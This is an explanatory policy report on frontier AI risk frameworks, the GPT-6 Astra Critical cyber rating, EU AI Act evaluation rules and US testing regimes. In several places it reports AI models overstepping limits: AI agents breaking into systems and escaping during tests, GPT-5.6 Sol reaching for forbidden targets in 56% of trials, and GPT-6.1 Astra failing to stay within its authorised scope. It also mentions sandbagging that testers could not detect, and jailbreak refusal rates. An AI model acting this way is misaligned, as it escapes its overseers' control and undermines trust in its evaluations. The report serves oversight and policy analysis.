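| Dangers covered | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
| Main evidence | Automated tests, then deeper studies | Tests of capability and behaviour, within a written risk analysis | "Early warning" tests and expert assessment |
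| What must follow | Adequate safeguards before release (High) and also during development (Critical) | Planned protections for each threshold | Safeguards and an estimate of residual risk, plus a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" |

All three companies define at least some thresholds against a fixed point in the past, which keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind sets its misuse levels against a world with no generative AI.

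The companies also consider competitors when they choose safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can count a rival's weaker safeguards as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve any decision that depends heavily on such a comparison.

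Outside reviewers have criticised how much the companies leave to their own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, objects that the company doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and leaves its leadership to decide what is sufficient.

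### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have the firmest commitment of the three. Under earlier versions of its policy, it pledged not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards for that model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) dropped this pledge in a complete rewrite of the policy, announced on 24 February.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but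 considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found detailed rules hard to write in advance. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability, and for 1% of computing power to go into elicitation. Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements in 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise buffer. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation, for the most dangerous abilities, is to protect model weights against the best-resourced attackers, which Anthropic says it can't promise to do alone.

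Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, it does not promise to delay but says it would strongly consider it.

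The change angered people who had taken the old pledge literally. One commenter in a forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, so the immediate effect on safety was small. The company did, however, drop requirements that would have applied later.

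Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a long pause, which could leave it unable to compete. It is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks, and the company could have kept a promise to delay that long.

The rewrite also seems to have shifted the burden of proof. From 2024 Anthropic required a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, so unclear evidence was not enough. In its Risk Reports it now discusses whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and it can answer "no" even if the evidence is unclear.

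### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary rating

When unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI has sometimes assumed that it has. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

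OpenAI's post and its framework describe High differently. In the post, a model qualifies if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework requires it to remove existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating them from beginning to end. A model that helps skilled intruders but can't work alone might meet the first description but not the second. This difference matters less when the rating is precautionary, because OpenAI doesn't have to establish exactly where the model falls.

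The consequences of a mistake were also modest, because OpenAI only had to give the model the safeguards for High, not withhold it. The company also gained experience before it needed stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company improved its cyber safeguards with each later release, for example by adding detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

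### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

Assuming that a model has reached a threshold is more disruptive at the Critical level than at lower ones, because OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. When OpenAI wrote this in 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

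On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. The company also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests.

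The threshold explains only part of the delay, since OpenAI was already slowing down because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed that break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's stricter approach to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. By 18 August, some work on Astra had resumed under the new controls, but a significant amount was still on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

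Four days later the company confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI described several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination.
- The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
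- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, starting from a single web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do what few human specialists can. But it doesn't match the exact wording of the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. The expert assessments OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. The definition also excludes human intervention, and it is hard to tell from OpenAI's account how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI had to judge that success against these targets implied success against many others. That seems right, because browsers and operating systems are among the hardest targets, and waiting for more successful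 attacks would have gained little.

The company's judgement about its safeguards is harder to assess. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The company also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts, so the real chance of getting useful help should be lower, but the refusal rate doesn't show how much lower.

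OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without permission. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the block. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the first test on an incident it had already studied and had trained Astra specifically to respect such limits.

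OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and began releasing Astra in early September. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

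OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra but not all of it, and one can reasonably argue either that this followed its own framework or that it did not. A strict reader could argue that all development should have halted until the company had published a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that in August it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that by September it had set out what the safeguards had to achieve. They had to prevent criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

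The order of events is a more serious problem. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so. It therefore worked out the requirements while deciding whether Astra met them, with a release waiting. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from early October to 9 November do not include an updated framework.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5

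Anthropic, by contrast, judged Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The threshold is high. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to making weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model must enable this team to get from designing the weapon to using it.

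A model could therefore save such a team months of work and still be below the threshold, if the team would need the specialist anyway. No ordinary test can establish whether a model could replace the specialist or only help the team. A high score on expert questions doesn't show that a model can choose the right design or notice that an experiment is failing for an unusual reason. A realistic test of the whole task would mean developing a weapon, so Anthropic has to reason from safer, narrower tests, and two careful experts could disagree about the same results.

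Anthropic had also revised the wording of the threshold on 26 May, weeks before its judgement on Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". Because the revision came so close to the decision, outsiders need to know whether the old wording would have led to the same conclusion. Anthropic could show this by reporting its conclusion under both wordings. The timing doesn't mean that the company changed the threshold to suit the model, and a definition does need correcting if it describes the wrong danger.

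This judgement affected safeguards less than one might expect, because Anthropic already requires protections at a lower threshold. That threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known types of weapon. These "ASL-3" protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and measures against theft of the weights. For a model that crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share ways to detect them with policymakers.

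Under Anthropic's plan, a finding that Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5 was over the threshold would have led to wider filters and more work with governments, but would not by itself have blocked the release. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a similar danger, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Its framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the same test results could delay a model at OpenAI but only change its filters at Anthropic.

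Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally, so judging a model to be below the threshold also spares the company from having to explain publicly whether it falls short.

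Anthropic's rules for outside review would not necessarily have applied to either decision. The company must get an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Being close to the weapons threshold doesn't trigger a review by itself, although a second opinion from specialists would be especially useful in that case.

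### GPT-6.1 Astra

None of the capability ratings described so far stopped a release outright, but OpenAI did stop one because of a finding about a model's propensities. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

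On 18 November OpenAI was still naming GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. According to its list of announcements, it had by then introduced another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and published safety information about a third, GPT-6.1 Terra.

The decision is surprising given the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model yet only weeks earlier. Good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't carry over to the next, even when the two are closely related. Developers often treat a model's capability results as evidence about its successor, since a successor is rarely much less capable, but they can't treat propensity results the same way.

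A model that goes beyond its instructions is more dangerous if it can break into well-defended computers than if it can only write emails. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour once its hacking ability reaches High, at least for large-scale internal use. One argument a developer can make for a model's safety is that it reliably follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra is presumably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, so when it failed to stay within its limits, OpenAI lost one of its main grounds for calling the release safe.

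OpenAI delayed the release rather than rely on its other protections, such as monitoring and restricted access, which suggests that it considered them too weak to make up for unreliable behaviour. It has since introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it accepts that these requirements slow its releases. The main text of its framework defines the hacking thresholds in some detail but gives no figure for how often a model may exceed its instructions, so the company will have to judge that when it decides whether GPT-6.1 Astra is ready.

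## What does the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, so they could change them freely, but the law now limits that freedom to some extent. The European Union requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, while California and New York mainly require them to publish a safety policy and follow it. None of the three sets a test score above which a company may not release a model.

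### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those "with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products that use a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A company can check this figure without testing what the model can do.

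According to the text of *Article 55* published by the Future of Life Institute, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The evaluation must include adversarial testing and follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist, since most official guidance is still in draft.

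The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its text on the most advanced models is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In an accompanying statement, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the computing threshold within a few years and ask the Commission to update the threshold or consider other criteria, such as capability.

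### Setting limits in advance

A company that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and must approve it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The company must always cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each of these dangers, Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in companies' own policies. The company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also outlines the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

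The code therefore leaves companies less choice than their own policies do. Anthropic's public policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's has none for manipulation, but both companies have signed the code, which requires tiers for both. They can put those tiers in a separate document for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules. OpenAI's public framework did not specify safeguards for the Critical level when GPT-6 Astra reached it. If the version for the AI Office had the same gap, OpenAI probably did not meet the code's requirements.

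Before release, the company compares the model's risk with its criteria and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around, but the code does not specify its size.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, market or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. A bad result therefore obliges the company to act, which it does not under the US misuse guideline. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to a regulator.

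### What Appendix 3 requires of a test

During development, signatories can run quick automated tests at points they chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the chapter, but the evaluations in the full assessment do. Signatories must complete that assessment at least once before putting the model on the market.

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code's glossary suggests ways to demonstrate internal validity (sound results within the test), including using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, keeping test data out of training, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the transcripts.

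A company may show external validity (results that hold outside the test) by documenting how the test differs from the real world, but listing the differences doesn't measure how much they matter. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial of novices, for example, could list such differences but couldn't adjust their results to account for them.

Reproducibility requires that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The company can show this by securely giving these materials to the AI Office, so it doesn't have to publish a dangerous test.

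Appendix 3.2 requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios and the tools the model will have in expected products. This is stricter than the US guideline, which only calls for evaluators to account for a shortfall. Companies may be unable to meet the requirement fully if the attacker is a government with years to spend. Since UK AISI's testers could not reliably detect sandbagging, a company can show that it tried to prevent it but probably not that it succeeded.

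Under Appendix 3.3, companies must also test their safeguards against deliberate attacks. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test should be.

Appendix 3.4 covers who runs the tests and what they need. An evaluator might qualify by holding a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method or having worked in the field for three years. The team needs adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough computing power, engineering support and time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, though this is not a fixed minimum.

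Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must also test the model. They may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. This goes further than Anthropic's policy, which requires an external review only in limited cases. But the company still decides whether to release the model.

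A company may go ahead without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty about the risk. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have passed the full assessment since, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

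To qualify for the second exception, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger. A much more capable model could meet this condition if the benchmarks are saturated. To prevent this, the code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and rules out the exception if any known difference between the models could materially increase the risk. The AI Office would still need to know the benchmarks well enough to recognise when equal scores don't show equal capability.

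### Reporting to the AI Office

By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it left and which foreseeable changes would invalidate its reasoning. These are also the main parts of a safety case.

The company must report its evaluation methods, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and all results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only flattering transcripts, though five examples will rarely reveal an uncommon problem. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and include any available reports from external evaluators.

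The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The full report may arrive after customers have started using the model.

Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if something seriously undermines a report's reasoning, such as a serious incident, a new tool for the model or evidence that a test lacked external validity. They also report serious incidents separately. These reports are due within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

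### Who has signed, and why

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, now lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

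Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and use other adequate means to show the European Commission that they do. The Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes their obligations more predictable.

Under Article 55, regulators presume that a company complies with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a formal European standard requested by the Commission. Until one is published, companies "may rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this benefit of following the code as a "presumption of conformity" too. The practical difference may be small, since the Commission and the EU member states' AI Board have endorsed the code as adequate. But in a dispute, a company that had followed the code would have a weaker legal position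 than one that had followed a harmonised standard.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can begin by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The procedural rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

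*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request safeguards against a risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set this condition for requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore apparently take a model off the market without testing it first, although a company would probably challenge such a decision in court.

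The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of these requests, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or otherwise breaks the rules, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

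The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A separate set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

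In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The code is more lenient, because it lets a company sell a model with dangerous abilities if the company judges that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

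On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not yet seem to have evaluated a model itself, restricted one, or fined a developer under these rules.

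Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The harm occurred during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

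The Commission's case is probably stronger for models that were already on sale, since the exclusion no longer applies to them. For unreleased models, it could point out that both companies signed a code that covers development as well as release. But the code is only a way of complying with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models its definition excludes.

### State laws in the United States

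California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use the results in release decisions. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

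SB 53 therefore mostly holds a company to the evaluations promised in its own policy. It has no equivalent of Appendix 3, so a company that promises only simple tests can comply by running them. The law doesn't forbid release because of any particular result, but releasing a model in breach of the published framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions, and the damage to its reputation may matter more.

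New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and closely follows SB 53 in requiring developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. Its deadline for reports is 72 hours. The ban would have given the state a direct way to stop a release, but a court would have had to decide what counts as "unreasonable" when experts can't agree on how to estimate the risk.

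Unlike SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, applied its thresholds as written and gave the results to the people who made the decision. A vague promise, such as OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, is much harder to audit. A yearly audit may also not find a breach until months after the model's release.

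Two California bills from 2025 cover the people who audit or certify AI systems. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct by them. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have a reason to seek it because it would give them some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, so the state would need to withdraw approval from careless ones.

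| Law or bill | What it mainly requires | Who checks | Can a result forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | Evaluation, risk criteria set in advance and a report | AI Office and external evaluators | Yes, if the risk fails the company's own criteria; the Commission can also restrict a model |
| SB 53 (California) | A published policy, and compliance with it | State attorney general | Only if the company's policy forbids it |
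| RAISE Act (New York) | A published policy, and compliance with it | State attorney general and a new state office | Only if the company's policy forbids it |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Proof, through an annual audit from 2028 | Independent auditors | The audit is yearly and not tied to a release |
| SB 813 (California, as introduced) | Nothing compulsory; certification is optional | Private bodies approved by the state | No |
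| AB 1405 (California, as introduced) | Enrolment of AI auditors | State agency | No |

A company could use much of the same material for the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53 and existing company policies.

### When voluntary guidance gains legal force

A law can give voluntary guidance some force by referring to it. Signatories of the EU code may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. When they list possible risks, they have to consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The code gives the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, under its former name, as an example. Signatories also explain how far their security measures follow international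 standards or other relevant guidance. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Under both regimes, a company may depart from the guidance but still has to consider it.

The Network's *Best Practice* does not automatically count as "best practice" under the EU code, which uses the term for the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. The code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", a higher standard, so a company could follow all of the Network's advice and still fall short. If the leading developers adopted the advice, it would become part of the minimum for everyone, which means developers partly set the standard that the regulator applies to them.

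Courts can also give guidance legal weight. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The court would have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The hospital might point out that the US misuse guideline recommends testing a model with its safeguards off, and that the developer never did. American courts often accept such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do, but not as conclusive evidence. The developer could argue that it used an equally good method, or that the guideline is only a draft. Even a developer that followed the guideline could lose if it ignored an obvious danger.

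SB 53 also gives legal force to a company's own promises, which may encourage companies to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though it gave other reasons. Lawmakers can limit this problem by specifying what a policy must contain. The EU code requires measurable tiers, while SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds.

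## Who should do the testing?

Outside the European Union, a developer can mostly decide who tests its models. It can do all the testing itself, give a government institute access, or invite an independent organisation such as METR.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Secrecy | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including training records and internal use | Knows the model best, but may know little about hostile groups | Decides what the public learns | Profits from a release |
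| Government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Can use classified knowledge of threats | Can protect state secrets, but may publish little | Doesn't sell the model, but its government may want the national industry to win |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Specialised, but has few staff | Usually wants to publish, subject to redactions | May depend on the developer for access or income |

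Developers have to do most of the testing, since they are best placed to check a model throughout training. But outsiders should also test the claims a release depends on, because the developer gains if people believe them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for such claims and to guard against blind spots. An outsider who only checks the developer's claims may still miss a danger that the developer never considered.

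Limited access also restricts what outside evaluators can find. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who sees only the correct booking will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### Government testing in the United States

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could compare a model's advice with secret knowledge about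 weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the institute since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these two companies and the three in its title as all the major American developers, although Meta is not among them. All the agreements are voluntary, and no law makes CAISI permanent.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. According to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they completed a new executive order. In June, after Trump had signed the order, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The Associated Press reports that the institute, by then called CAISSI,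 had still not resumed publishing them in November. NIST has continued to issue guidance, such as its draft on uplift studies, so the halt seems to apply mainly to findings about particular models.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could show attackers which methods work. But CAISI could publish its conclusions without those details. Unless it does, customers and other governments can't compare a developer's claims with what the official testers found.

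A government tester is more independent of the developer than the developer's own staff, but it also needs some protection from the government. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. The government planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think this could bring the institute more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the technology industry.

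### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the halt on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

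The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the government's access comes before the release to partners.

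The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. A full 30 days would be similar to the EU code's example of 20 business days (about four weeks) for an evaluation, but the government may get less.

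On 3 August an official said that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Stanciuc (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) describes it as a way to test advanced American models' ability to hack. The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and does not appear to have done so since, so the public can read the order but not the threshold or the tests.

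The government could publish the framework's rules but keep the test questions secret, since secret tests are harder to contaminate. Developers could then plan for a review, and outsiders could judge whether the review was thorough.

### Testing on data that developers can't see

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, is a public programme that protects its test data while still explaining how it works. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), organisations contribute original datasets that have never been public, each with a meaningful task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data in an isolated environment. NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model.

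AITE's first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with evaluations due to begin in August 2026. Defense One presents AITE as a safety programme, but these tasks seem to measure mainly how well a model does useful work. The results could help a laboratory choose a model for reading genomic images, but they would provide little evidence about whether the same model could help an attacker. AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

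### The White House accord

The US government has also asked developers to hire outside checkers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

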